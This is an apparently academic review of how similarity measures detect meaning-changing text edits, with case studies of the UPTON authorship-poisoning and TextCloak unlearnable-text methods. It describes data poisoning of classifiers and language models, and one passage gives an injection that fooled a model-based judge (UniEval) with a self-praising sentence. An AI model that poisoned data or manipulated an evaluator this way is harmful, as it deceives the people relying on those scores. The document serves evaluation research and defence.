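The margin is 0 if the edited sentence scores the same as the original, and 1 if it scores the same as an unrelated sentence. Dividing by the measure's own range makes the results comparable whatever the baseline. With the encoder CamemBERTv2, the average BERTScores after scaling were 1.000 for the original sentences, 0.982 for the edited ones and 0.193 for unrelated ones, so the margin is 0.018/0.807, or 0.022.

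| Measure | Identical | Edited | Unrelated | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment in both directions | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 |
| Language model as judge | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 |
| Share of words in common | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 |
| Sentence embeddings (LaBSE) | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 0.039 |
| BERTScore (CamemBERTv2) | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 |

All seven embedding-based measures in the study had margins between 0.022 and 0.039, making them less sensitive than a crude count of shared words. Yet all seven scored the unedited sentence higher every time. Reporting only such rankings, like the 98% in *DEMETR*, can make a measure look much more useful than it is.

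### Numbers

*FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a BERTScore of 0.97 between "The company reported a 2% revenue increase" and the same sentence with 20%. In another of its examples, "Revenue increased by 4%" scores 0.9764 against a version with 40% but only 0.9639 against a version with 3.56%, even though 3.56% is much closer to 4%.

The calculation doesn't represent the size of a number, and the tokenizer explains most of this result. It splits "3.56" into "3", "." and "56", while "4" and "40" are single tokens. The pair with 4% and 40% therefore lines up token for token, and the embeddings of "4" and "40" are close enough to match well. The pair with the smaller numerical difference has leftover tokens that match badly.

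Huang and colleagues also tested this on thousands of financial sentences. When they changed one number by varying random amounts, BERTScore with a standard BERT encoder scored the nearest value higher than the farthest in 92% of cases. When they compared changes across two different sentences, the smaller change scored higher in 67% of cases, and in 48% for a second set of changes made by fixed rules. The second set is only a rough test because it includes rewrites that keep the value, such as 110 million to 0.11 billion. An encoder trained on financial text did no better.

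The size of a change hardly matters when checking edits. A growth rate of 3% is a different claim from one of 2%, and a few lines of code that extract and compare the numbers will catch the difference.

### Names, roles and missing text

Swapping two parties within a sentence may be the hardest edit to detect. Averaged over thirteen measures, including the good ones, Baral's margin was 0.333 for a dropped negation and 0.241 for changing "must" to "may", but only 0.035 for swapping insurer and insured. The last figure is based on fourteen pairs. Detection of swapped names was even worse in *REBEAL*, where BERTScore scored the damaged reference above the clean one in 95% of cases. Two measures trained on human ratings of translations did so in 23% and 27% of cases.

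The standard test for changes in who did what to whom is PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share nearly all their words. For example, "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" are typical of the pairs that are not paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues compared the part of PAWS drawn from questions on the website Quora with ordinary pairs of Quora questions. They reported the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen pair of paraphrases scores higher than a randomly chosen pair of non-paraphrases. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

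| Measure | Ordinary question pairs | PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore F1 with idf weighting | 0.777 | 0.693 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.761 | 0.685 |
| BLEU | 0.707 | 0.527 |
| BERT trained on ordinary pairs | 0.963 | 0.351 |
| BERT trained on both kinds | – | 0.831 |

Zhang and colleagues correctly conclude that BERTScore is more robust than competing metrics such as BLEU, which drops almost to chance. But an AUC of 0.693 means that in about three comparisons out of ten, the pair with a different meaning scores higher than the true paraphrase. That error rate is too high for judging a single edit. In the last two rows, a classifier trained only on ordinary pairs did worse than guessing on PAWS, presumably because it had learned to treat shared words as a sign of shared meaning. After training on word-swapped pairs, it reached 0.831. BERT can therefore represent word order fairly well, but BERTScore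 loses much of that information when it averages the best matches.

Missing text is easier to catch, though not always from F1. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, cut the ends off news summaries and scored them against summaries that other people had written. Recall fell, but precision rose enough that F1 did not fall. The same cuts did lower F1 for translations that closely resembled their references. A light edit is like the translations, but a wholesale rewrite is more like the summaries, so recall is the score to check for missing text in a rewrite.

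### Edit distance

Edit distance is the smallest number of words that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the words of the two texts, and $D(i,j)$ is the distance between the first *i* words of one and the first *j* of the other, then

$$D(i,j)=\min\begin{cases}D(i-1,j)+1\\ D(i,j-1)+1\\ D(i-1,j-1)+[a_i\neq b_j]\end{cases}$$

The three lines stand for deleting a word, inserting one, and keeping or replacing one. The bracket is 1 if the words differ and 0 if they match. A program fills in a table starting from $D(i,0)=i$ and $D(0,j)=j$, then reads the answer from the last cell.

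Edit distance is close to useless as a measure of meaning. Dropping "not" from "The clinic did not raise its fees in March" gives a distance of 1, while the fair paraphrase "There was no increase in the clinic's fees in March" is 7 edits away. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) makes the same point, noting that such measures place "The cat sat on a mat" nearer to "The mat sat on a cat" than to "My cat sat on a rug".

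The same calculation also shows which words changed, so a reviewer who sees "not" among the deletions needs no further measure to detect the change of meaning.

### Sentence-embedding similarity

Sentence-embedding similarity is a single cosine between the embeddings of two whole passages. It detects when a passage has changed subject, and unlike edit distance, it can recognise a paraphrase that shares few words with the original. But *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) argues that this similarity mostly reflects topic and leaves out features such as negation. If so, a sentence and its opposite can score as similar because they share a topic.

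Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited working software that used such a score to check whether a rewritten instruction kept its meaning. The software flagged any rewrite with a cosine below 0.60, but it flagged none of the 56 edits Frias made that changed the meaning. One edit changed an instruction to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness into an instruction to administer it, and that pair scored 0.9608.

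A stricter threshold would not have let the software separate harmful edits from faithful rewrites, because their scores overlap almost completely. The harmful edits scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, and fifteen faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993. The scores overlap because people naturally keep much of the original wording when they reverse its meaning. In Frias's material, a natural reversal shared about 72% of its distinct words with the original, while a complete restatement in new words shared about 6%. Any score based on wording will therefore tend to be higher for the reversal.

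Embeddings contain some information about meaning. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best encoders separated them with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90, although the encoder in the audited software stayed near chance. But the best thresholds for closely and distantly worded pairs differed by 0.11 to 0.56, depending on the encoder and task. These results come from sets of ten pairs per condition, labeled by one person, so the exact values are uncertain.

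The choice of encoder matters, and general leaderboards are a poor guide to it. *Sentence Smith* (2025) tested whether embedding models place a sentence closer to a true paraphrase than to a version with altered meaning. The models failed 29% of the time with negated sentences. A small model that led its size class on a popular leaderboard ranked twentieth in this test.

### Entailment in both directions

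An entailment model reads two texts and estimates the probability that the first implies the second. Running it both ways turns the definition of a meaning-preserving edit into a score. If $E(a\to b)$ is the estimated probability that *a* implies *b*, the score for clean text *x* and perturbed text *y* is

$$\min\{E(x\to y),\;E(y\to x)\}$$

Taking the minimum of the two directions is right because a failure in either one is enough to indicate a change of meaning. In Baral's test, the minimum had a margin of 0.670, against 0.424 and 0.473 for the two directions on their own. The separate values are also worth keeping. A low $E(x\to y)$ suggests that the edit added or altered something, and a low $E(y\to x)$ suggests that it dropped or weakened something.

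This was by far that study's best result, but Frias got a much worse one. An entailment model separated harmful edits from faithful rewrites with an AUC of 0.831 on one set of texts, but only 0.533 on a set written in a separate session. The second set had only forty pairs, and the confidence interval runs from 0.36 to 0.71, so the model may have been useless or moderately good.

Both results can be correct, because the two tests measured different things. Baral's set has no faithful paraphrases, so a model that reacts to every change would do well on it. Frias's test penalises that behaviour. Baral acknowledges the missing control and notes that the edits resemble the examples on which developers train entailment models. The table contains another sign that the model is oversensitive. When a sentence was paired with itself, the model's score averaged only about 0.78 and exceeded 0.99 for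 just 1.3% of such pairs. A threshold of 0.9 would reject a good deal of unchanged text.

Entailment models therefore seem best for flagging text that a person then checks. They detect many of the changes in meaning that embeddings miss, but they also raise false alarms.

### A language model as judge

One can also ask a large language model whether the two texts mean the same thing. The model can use context and general knowledge, and it can identify the words that change the meaning. In Baral's study, this measure agreed best with people. Its scores correlated at 0.755 with law students' average ratings of simplified insurance clauses, compared with 0.597 between one student's ratings and the average of the others.

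The same judge gave an average score of 6.69 out of 10 to clauses whose legal force had been changed. Baral attributes this to the instructions to deduct one point per error, since reversing a clause counts as only one error. Replacing them with a plain request that didn't list error types raised the margin from 0.421 to 0.687, while repeating the test with the same wording changed it by only 0.002. A judge's fidelity score therefore means little unless the study prints the prompt.

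The judge also scored equivalent errors differently. Replacing "must" with "may" scored 4.72 on average, while the reverse scored 8.02. The scores seem to reflect how serious the change was, but both edits fail the two-way test. Asking the judge one yes-or-no question for each direction of implication, and requiring it to quote any words that fail, should help with both problems, though none of these studies tried exactly that.

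An attacker can write text that manipulates the model judging it. He et al. tested UniEval, which scores a summary by the probability that a language model answers "yes" to questions about it. They replaced the summary with a sentence saying "this is a really coherent and consistent summary". That sentence scored 0.905 overall, while human summaries scored 0.864. UniEval is old and its underlying model is small, so this attack is probably less effective on current judges. Still, someone who poisons data has good reason to try it, and a simple overlap score readily detects it.

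### Setting a threshold against human judgements

We can't tell whether a score of 0.95 is good or bad until somebody has checked how people judge edits with that score. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) did this in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* for two programs that replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier makes a mistake. These programs attack a model after training, so this isn't poisoning, but they make the same kind of edits.

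The programs TextFooler and GeneticAttack already had similarity thresholds, and their developers claimed that the edits preserved meaning. Morris and colleagues showed people the original and edited passages side by side and asked whether they agreed that the meaning was preserved, on a scale where 4 means "agree" and 3 means "not sure". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. One of TextFooler's edits turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

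To find better thresholds, they first asked people whether swapping one word for another would preserve a sentence's meaning, and compared the answers with the cosine similarity of the two words. From this they set a minimum word similarity of 0.9. Keeping that fixed, they generated edits with minimum sentence similarities of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, and collected ten ratings for each of a hundred examples at every level. The average rating reached "agree" at 0.98.

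The stricter program was much less successful, as the figures for the three sets of reviews show:

| Reviews | Meaning rating before | After | Attack success before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (films) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (businesses) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Movie Review (single sentences) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Most of the attack's apparent success had come from edits that changed the meaning or broke the grammar. Removing the word threshold raised success on the single sentences from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the sentence threshold raised it to 28.7%. The word threshold probably had the larger effect because its embeddings came from a method designed to push antonyms apart, which ordinary encoders don't do.

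*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports a "real" success rate alongside the usual one, estimated from how many of the successful edits human annotators judge to have the same meaning as the original. Studies of poisoned text could similarly report how much of the poisoning's effect remains when they leave out the edits that people reject.

The figure of 0.98 applies to one sentence encoder, used on reviews after a word filter and a grammar checker, and is not a general standard. At that score the *average* edit became acceptable, but many individual edits were still unacceptable, and raters often disagreed about the same pair. With a different encoder, Frias found harmful edits that scored as high as 0.9997.

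The wording of the question put to raters also affects the result. Morris and colleagues warn against asking how "similar" two texts are, because people call sentences similar when they share most of their words. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) proposes a six-level scale with a description for each level, such as "Some key information is different" for level 2. These descriptions give raters something more definite to look for.

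Agreement with human ratings on ordinary edits is not enough reason to choose a measure either. In Baral's study, the difference in length between the original and simplified clause had a correlation of 0.641 with the law students' ratings, higher than that of any embedding measure. Simplified clauses mostly go wrong by leaving things out, so shorter ones got lower marks. But the difference in length had the lowest margin of all on the statutes, 0.011, because changing "must" to "may" barely alters the length.

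The test set therefore needs both pairs with nearly the same wording but different meanings and pairs with different wording but the same meaning, two kinds that seldom occur together in natural data. Frias adds that someone who didn't build the check should write some of the pairs. Frias tuned a rule that combined cosine similarity with word overlap, then tried it on two other sets of texts. Its accuracy was 0.750 on the project's own set and 0.533 on the set from a separate writing session.

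A reviewer should also read a random sample of the edits that pass. If 100 of them contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3% (the upper 95% confidence bound), or 300 errors in a corpus of 10,000 edited passages.

### When the measure has already steered the editing

Editing programs often try many versions of a passage and keep one that scores well on some measure of similarity. That score isn't independent evidence that the edit preserved the meaning, because selecting for high scores favors both faithful edits and edits that the measure wrongly scores as similar.

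Suppose a check wrongly accepts 2% of unfaithful edits. If a program tries 40 unfaithful versions of one passage, and the errors are independent, the chance that the check accepts at least one is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. The errors of a real measure are not independent, which can make things worse, because a program that finds one kind of unfaithful edit that the measure accepts can use it again in every passage.

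TextFooler checked sentence similarity throughout its search, but people were still unsure about the results. The check probably helped, since Morris and colleagues suspect that it explains TextFooler's lead over GeneticAttack. Using a measure to guide edits is sensible, but it is a mistake to report the same measure afterwards as if it were a finding. Zhao and colleagues' *TextCloak* raises this problem because it uses one encoder both to reward its editor and to measure the outcome.

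A related bias can appear even without any search, when the same model is used to write and score text. He et al. had GPT-2 models of different sizes continue passages from Wikipedia, then measured the perplexity of the continuations. Under the smallest GPT-2, the small model's text had a perplexity of 21.1 and the large model's text 24.4, so the small model seemed to write better. Under OPT-2.7b, a model from another developer, the order reversed, with perplexities of 24.2 and 17.2. They advise against evaluating text with the model that produced it. The same caution should apply when a language model paraphrases a text and then grades the paraphrase.

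Switching to another encoder only partly solves the problem. All seven embedding measures in Baral's study missed the same edits, so if one measure misses an edit, the others probably will too. An independent check should use a different method from the one that guided the search. For example, if the search used an embedding, the check could use an entailment model. People should also read at least a sample of the edited text.

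### Checking one pair

Suppose a hospital leaflet contains this sentence, and an editor has perturbed it:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Clean | Patients over 65 must not take the tablets before the morning scan. |
| Perturbed | Patients over 65 should not take the pills before the morning scan. |

The first and easiest check is a short program that lists the changed words and compares the numbers, names, units, negations and words of obligation in both versions. Here the edit distance is 2 out of 12 words. The number 65 and the word "not" are unchanged, but "must" has become "should", which is enough reason to read the sentence.

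The next check is BERTScore, with precision and recall reported separately. If the two changed words match at 0.93 and the other ten at 0.98 (invented values), the raw score is 0.972, or 0.83 after rescaling with the RoBERTa-large baseline. If the editor had changed only "tablets" to "pills", the rescaled score would have been 0.86. Weakening the obligation therefore lowers the rescaled score by less than 0.03, which no sensible threshold would catch. At this stage the score is useful for finding passages that have gone badly wrong, and this passage is not one of them.

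The entailment model then runs in both directions, from the original text to the edited text and back. "Patients must not" implies "patients should not", so the first score ought to be high. Advice against something doesn't prohibit it, so the second score ought to be lower. If it is, the edit probably weakened or dropped something. If both scores are high, the changed verb still needs an explanation, because these models miss some changes in meaning.

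A language-model judge, preferably unrelated to the model that made the edit, reads the original and edited sentences with their surrounding paragraphs. It answers separately whether each sentence follows from the other. If one doesn't, it quotes the words responsible.

A person makes the final decision with the whole leaflet at hand. If its first page explains that "should" marks a strict requirement, changing "must" to "should" is harmless. Otherwise the edit fails, and the editor has to restore "must". The person also checks the word "pills", which many people use for capsules too. If the hospital gives out both, the edited sentence forbids more than the original did. Any further change goes through all the same checks again.

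## Replacing words: the UPTON authorship study

Someone who writes anonymously, such as a whistleblower, can be identified through posts they signed on another website. Anyone can collect signed posts, train a classifier to recognise each writer, and run it on the anonymous text. UPTON, a system by Wang and colleagues, helps the publisher of the signed posts defend against this. It replaces a few words in each post before release, so that a classifier trained on the posts will attribute the writer's other texts to somebody else. The anonymous texts need no editing, which matters because the publisher never sees them.

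Wang and colleagues used BERTScore to argue that the edited posts kept their original meaning. For each variant of the method, they reported the score alongside the accuracy of classifiers trained on the edited posts, which makes the study useful for examining BERTScore as evidence.

### Picking the words

The publisher first trains a surrogate, a BERT model that predicts who wrote a post. The publisher then uses TextFooler to edit each post until the surrogate predicts the wrong author. TextFooler was designed to attack classifiers that have already been trained (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019, *Is BERT Really Robust?*).

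TextFooler begins by ranking the words of a post by importance. It deletes one word at a time and records how far the classifier's confidence falls:

$$I_i=F_Y(X)-F_Y(X_{\setminus i})$$

Here *X* is the post, $X_{\setminus i}$ is the post without its *i*-th word, and $F_Y$ is the probability the surrogate classifier gives the true author *Y*. If the classifier gives the true author 0.90 for the whole post and 0.65 without the word "charming", that word has an importance of 0.25. When deleting a word makes the classifier predict a different author, the word's importance also includes the rise in that author's probability.

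TextFooler then looks for a replacement for the most important word, skipping function words such as "the". It collects up to 50 of the nearest words in an embedding space built for finding synonyms, with a minimum cosine similarity of 0.7, and keeps those with the same part of speech. It tries each remaining word in the text and rejects any that lowers the sentence-embedding similarity, measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), below a threshold. If any of the surviving words change the classifier's answer, TextFooler picks the one with the highest similarity and stops. Otherwise it picks the word that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word in the ranking. The search is greedy, meaning that it never reconsiders an earlier swap.

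Most of TextFooler's effect comes from the ranking. In Jin and colleagues' test on single-sentence film reviews, it cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. When they replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

### Which wrong author to aim at

Wang and colleagues compared three poisoning strategies. Non-target poisoning stops changing a post once the surrogate model attributes it to anyone but its true author. Sample-wide poisoning picks a wrong author for each post separately and changes the post to make the surrogate attribute it to that author. They took this idea from a tool that protects photographs against facial recognition. Class-wide poisoning, which they introduced, picks one wrong author for all of a writer's posts.

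UPTON chooses that author by editing 100 of the writer's posts with the non-target strategy and picking the wrong author the surrogate predicts most often. This is usually someone whose writing the surrogate already confuses with the writer's, so a few swaps are enough. If TextFooler can't make the surrogate predict the chosen author in two attempts, UPTON falls back on the non-target strategy. If that fails too, UPTON releases the post unedited.

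Suppose UPTON edits all of Ada's posts to have the features that the surrogate associates with Ben. The posts still appear under Ada's name, so a classifier trained on them learns to associate those features with Ada, and it later attributes Ben's anonymous writing to her. Ben is therefore protected by the edits to Ada's posts, and only a publisher with access to everybody's posts can arrange this. Sample-wide poisoning instead gives Ada's posts the features of many different authors, and the trained classifier can treat those posts as noise.

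UPTON chooses each author's target separately, so some authors may not be anyone's target. A classifier may still recognise those authors fairly well, although Wang and colleagues describe the result as a circle of defence in which authors exchange places. The study reports only accuracy over all authors, so it doesn't show whether some of them had no protection.

### Results on four datasets

The experiments used opinion pieces by 10 contributors to *The Western Journal* (WJO), two sets of film reviews, one by 10 IMDb users and one by 62, and emails by 100 Enron employees. The training sets ranged from 600 texts for WJO to 30,000 for Enron. Wang and colleagues trained RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller, faster version of BERT) as the attacker's models and tested them on unedited texts by the same writers. This table gives the RoBERTa results, with each BERTScore followed by the accuracy,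 both in per cent.

| Dataset | Accuracy after clean training | Non-target | Sample-wide | Class-wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WJO | 76.87 | 98.72 / 70.14 | 93.47 / 59.41 | 95.32 / 29.39 |
| IMDb10 | 98.65 | 98.36 / 74.53 | 91.68 / 68.45 | 97.30 / 39.02 |
| IMDb62 | 95.23 | 98.92 / 77.48 | 92.84 / 71.41 | 96.64 / 31.27 |
| Enron | 89.93 | 97.35 / 66.36 | 90.38 / 65.10 | 97.02 / 34.55 |

On IMDb10, sample-wide poisoning changed the text most by BERTScore but lowered accuracy by only about 30 points, while class-wide poisoning changed the text much less and lowered accuracy by nearly 60. The pattern was the same on the other three datasets and with DistilBERT, where class-wide accuracies were between 34.79% and 36.74%. The damage depended on whether the edits shifted all of a writer's posts in the same direction. BERTScore can't measure this because it compares each post only with its own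 clean version.

Whether an accuracy of about 35% is impractical for an attacker, as the published abstract claims, depends on the number of suspects. With 62 authors who write equally often, guessing would be right 1.6% of the time, so a classifier that is right 31% of the time is about nineteen times as accurate. With 100 Enron employees, the ratio would be about 35. Such a model might be good enough for an investigator who only wants a shortlist, but Wang and colleagues report how often its top answer was right, not how often the true author was among its first five.

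### When clean posts are already public

A publisher that adopts UPTON today has usually been posting unedited text for years. Wang and colleagues simulated this by giving the attacker clean texts with the correct names, along with poisoned texts by the same authors. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDb10 as the poisoned share of the training data varies. The last row gives the average BERTScore of the poisoned texts.

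| Poisoned share | Non-target | Sample-wide | Class-wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 98.58 | 97.72 | 36.18 |
| 50% | 97.99 | 98.63 | 41.64 |
| 25% | 99.05 | 98.25 | 58.01 |
| BERTScore | 97.29 | 90.71 | 97.33 |

The non-target and sample-wide strategies stopped working when the training set included some clean texts. Even with three quarters of the texts poisoned, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the 98.65% reached with clean training. On IMDb62 it rose slightly in some cases. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that weak perturbations act as extra training and make the classifier more robust.

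This scenario also contains the study's clearest evidence that similarity scores can't distinguish harmless edits from effective ones. Non-target and class-wide poisoning had almost the same average BERTScore, 97.29 and 97.33. At a poisoned share of 75%, however, RoBERTa was right 98.58% of the time under non-target poisoning and 36.18% of the time under class-wide poisoning.

The class-wide result at 25% is a little puzzling. Clean texts outnumber poisoned ones three to one, so one would expect the classifier to follow the majority. The order of training may partly explain this, since a model that learns the clean texts first could lose some of what it learned when it trains on the poisoned ones. Wang and colleagues tested that order in a separate experiment. The publisher released poisoned texts in batches, and the attacker kept retraining a RoBERTa classifier that had started on clean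 ones. On IMDb62, accuracy dropped to 36.34% after 10,000 class-wide texts but stayed at about 95% with the other two strategies.

The choice of surrogate made little difference. With IMDb10 and a poisoned share of 50%, Wang and colleagues tried every pairing of BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT in which the surrogate differed from the attacker's model. Accuracy was between 33% and 45% each time.

### The spelling-correction test

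An attacker who suspects poisoning might try to clean the text before training. Wang and colleagues tested this by running the poisoned posts through NeuSpell, a neural spelling corrector. NeuSpell made about as many corrections per text to class-wide text as to clean text (0.0925 against 0.0893 on WJO, and 0.1312 against 0.1319 on IMDb10). After correction, class-wide accuracy was 40.60% on WJO and 24.70% on IMDb10. They conclude that spelling correction can't effectively remove the poison.

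A spelling corrector probably can't undo TextFooler's changes, because TextFooler swaps one dictionary word for another and leaves no misspellings to correct. Replacing rare words with common ones, or paraphrasing the posts, would have been a harder test.

RoBERTa's accuracy after NeuSpell correction was 11 points higher on WJO and 14 points lower on IMDb10 than without correction. Since NeuSpell altered so few words, much of this is presumably variation between training runs. If so, small differences elsewhere in the study, such as 66.36% versus 65.10% on Enron, are very weak evidence of a real effect. The gap between class-wide poisoning and the other strategies is far too large to explain this way.

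### The claim that the posts mean the same

In December 2022, the abstract of an early version of the UPTON paper reported BERTScores above 0.95, described them as very close to 1.00, and concluded that the meaning had not changed at all. The abstract that Wang and colleagues published a year later makes the more cautious claim that the texts are still readable, and gives a BERTScore above 0.9 as the example. But a high BERTScore doesn't show that a text is readable either, because BERTScore estimates similarity, and a clumsy sentence can be very similar to a well-written one.

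The scores are also hard to interpret because the paper describes the encoder only as "an independent BERT encoder". It doesn't specify the model, the layer, or whether the scores are rescaled.

Suppose, purely as a hypothetical, that the scores are raw F1 values from RoBERTa-large. With that encoder's baseline of 0.831, the class-wide score on IMDb10 would become

$$\frac{0.973-0.831}{1-0.831}\approx 0.84$$

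A score of 0.84 still suggests a light edit, but the published threshold of 0.9 would become only 0.41.

### A second measure that adds nothing

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues compare BERTScore with USE similarity on 500 pairs of original and perturbed texts from each dataset. They take the agreement between the two scores as further evidence that UPTON preserves meaning. USE is a poor choice for this check because TextFooler had already used it to reject every swap that scored too low.

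The figures also seem to be wrong. The rows for IMDb10 and IMDb62 are identical, with a BERTScore of 92.44% and a USE similarity of 92.69% in both. Two different sets of reviews are very unlikely to match to two decimal places on both measures. All eight numbers in the table also appear in another appendix table, which lists BERTScores for the batch-release experiment. The BERTScore column contains that table's values for IMDb10, and the USE column contains its values for IMDb62. In that table, 92.44% and 92.69% are the scores for sample-wide poisoning, which isn't the strategy that the comparison is supposed to describe.

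This looks like a copying error and needn't cast doubt on the accuracy results. But it leaves the study without reliable USE figures, so BERTScore is the only numerical evidence that the posts kept their meaning.

### What the swaps look like

The paper shows the same film review edited under each poisoning strategy. Non-target poisoning changed a single quotation mark. Class-wide poisoning changed "very charming" to "really charming", a natural substitute. Sample-wide poisoning replaced 8 of 60 words. "Straight", in a remark about sexual orientation, became "true", "the pleasure of meeting" a celebrity became "the pleasure of merging", and "Butch knows best" became "Butch knows considerably". Wang and colleagues concede that some of these swaps hurt readability. The review comes from the IMDb10 dataset, where sample-wide poisoning still has an average BERTScore of 91.68%, above the abstract's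 threshold of 0.9.

In a second review, class-wide poisoning replaced three words. Changing "glad" to "happy" and "film" to "movie" was harmless, but the third swap changed "while Jan fakes a new boyfriend" to "when Jan fakes a new boyfriend". The clean sentence describes two subplots that run side by side, but the perturbed one can suggest that the first happens only when the second does. The change is small, but it probably fails the two-way test.

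"True" can be a synonym for "straight", but not in this sentence. Jin and colleagues list this kind of error among TextFooler's weaknesses, and give an example in which "testify" replaces "shows" in a sentence about a man showing ransom money. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, measured how common the problem is. They took words that TextFooler had replaced in news stories, found the 30 nearest words in the same embedding space, and looked them up in WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by sense. Of the 30 candidates, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 were synonyms in a wrong sense, and 1.55 were other forms of the same word. WordNet didn't list the remaining 27 or so as related in any of these ways. Some of those may still be acceptable in context, since no dictionary is complete, but the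 program clearly depends on its later checks to remove bad candidates.

The USE check doesn't do this well. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words with different kinds of substitute and computed the similarity for a window of 15 words around each swap, as TextFooler does. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms, and synonyms in the wrong sense scored as high as those in the right one. Even random common words mostly kept the similarity above 0.80, while attacks of this kind often set their threshold at around 0.85 or lower. (TextFooler's embedding space does keep antonyms out of the candidate list, so at least that error should be rare in UPTON's posts.)

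TextFooler may have a further weakness in how it applies the check. Jin and colleagues write that it compares each new version with the source text, but their printed algorithm compares it with the version that already contains the earlier swaps. If a program followed the algorithm literally, the text could drift from the original in small steps that each pass the check.

### No human ratings

Wang and colleagues report no human ratings of whether the clean and perturbed posts mean the same thing, though such ratings would have been the simplest way to support the claim. The nearest substitute is research on TextFooler itself, which has produced very different results.

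Jin and colleagues had two people judge whether each of 100 edited film-review sentences was similar to the original, dissimilar or ambiguous. Scored as 1, 0 and 0.5, their judgements averaged 0.91. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) got a far less favourable result in *BERT is Robust!*. They showed crowdworkers a short fragment of text before and after a single swap, with the changed word highlighted, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the change preserved the meaning. TextFooler's swaps averaged 3.47, on the "disagree" side of neutral, and only 24% scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"). Hauser and colleagues think people who compare two long, nearly identical texts don't bother with the details, so researchers should show raters exactly what changed.

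A post with several swaps is only as faithful as its worst one. If *q* is the share of acceptable swaps and *p(i)* is the probability that an edit makes *i* swaps, the expected share of fully acceptable edits is

$$\sum_i p(i)\,q^i$$

With *q* at 0.24, an edit with one swap has a 24% chance of being acceptable, and an edit with three has about a 1.4% chance. Using the actual numbers of swaps, Hauser and colleagues estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks kept the meaning. The formula wrongly assumes that swaps are independent, but Hauser and colleagues argue that the estimate is, if anything, too high.

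Applying the 4% directly to UPTON would be unfair. Hauser and colleagues studied news stories and business reviews, and the settings they list for TextFooler allow a word similarity as low as 0.5. Class-wide poisoning also targets an author who is easy to reach, so it may need fewer and milder swaps. Even so, replacing "meeting" with "merging" just once would embarrass a columnist whose name appears beside the edited post, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that writers with a strong personal style may object to the edits.

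### Small classifiers and later work

UPTON poisoned only small models from the BERT family (standard BERT has 110 million parameters), all trained to choose from a fixed list of authors' names. Class-wide poisoning needs that list because it moves one author's posts into the region the model assigns to another author, and a model trained to write answers has no such regions.

Later research on hiding authorship has mostly edited the text whose author is to be hidden, rather than the attacker's training data. *ALISON* presents a method more than ten times faster than its competitors, which is useful because Wang and colleagues expected UPTON to delay each post while the site computed its edits. *ALISON*'s main tests again used transformer classifiers, the family that includes BERT. Unlike the UPTON study, Bao and Carpuat (2024), in *Keep it Private*, had people evaluate the edited text, in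 addition to computing automatic scores.

Wang and colleagues considered using a large language model to disguise the author but decided against it. They expected the cost to be too high for a busy platform, and they found that GPT-3.5 tended to rewrite posts in its own style. In their example, the "creepy sexual tension" between two characters became "an eerie undercurrent of ambiguous tension", which loses the point of the remark.

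Researchers who want to make text unlearnable in general have also grown more doubtful of word swaps. *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (2024) reports a significant gap in the feasibility of making text unlearnable, particularly because text is made of discrete words, and reports that an earlier method that searches for the best substitutions needs too much computation for long texts. Zhao and colleagues go further and argue that protections built for classifiers do not carry over to the fine-tuning of large language models.

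## Rewriting whole passages: the TextCloak study

TextCloak, which Zhao and colleagues published in July 2026, protects questions that come with answers. Before the owner publishes them, a language model rewrites each question and leaves the answer unchanged. People can still answer the rewritten questions, but a model fine-tuned on them does worse on new questions of the same kind. In the most extreme case, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, answered 37.7% of school science questions correctly after training on the rewritten text, compared with 91.9% after training on clean text. Similarity between the rewritten and clean text averaged 0.95 across all the datasets.

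Earlier attempts at unlearnable text mostly depended on labels. Unlike UPTON, TextCloak has no fixed list of labels to exploit, because most questions have their own answers.

### Unlearnable text before TextCloak

The idea comes from work on images. *Unlearnable Examples* (2021) added imperceptible noise to pictures to make a model's training loss on them as small as possible. A model learns by correcting its errors, so it learns little from pictures on which it already makes almost none.

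Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Make Text Unlearnable*, adapted this to text by replacing one word in each training example. They alternated between training a small network and looking for the replacements that lowered its loss most:

$$\min_{\theta}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{\eta_i}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i\circ\eta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

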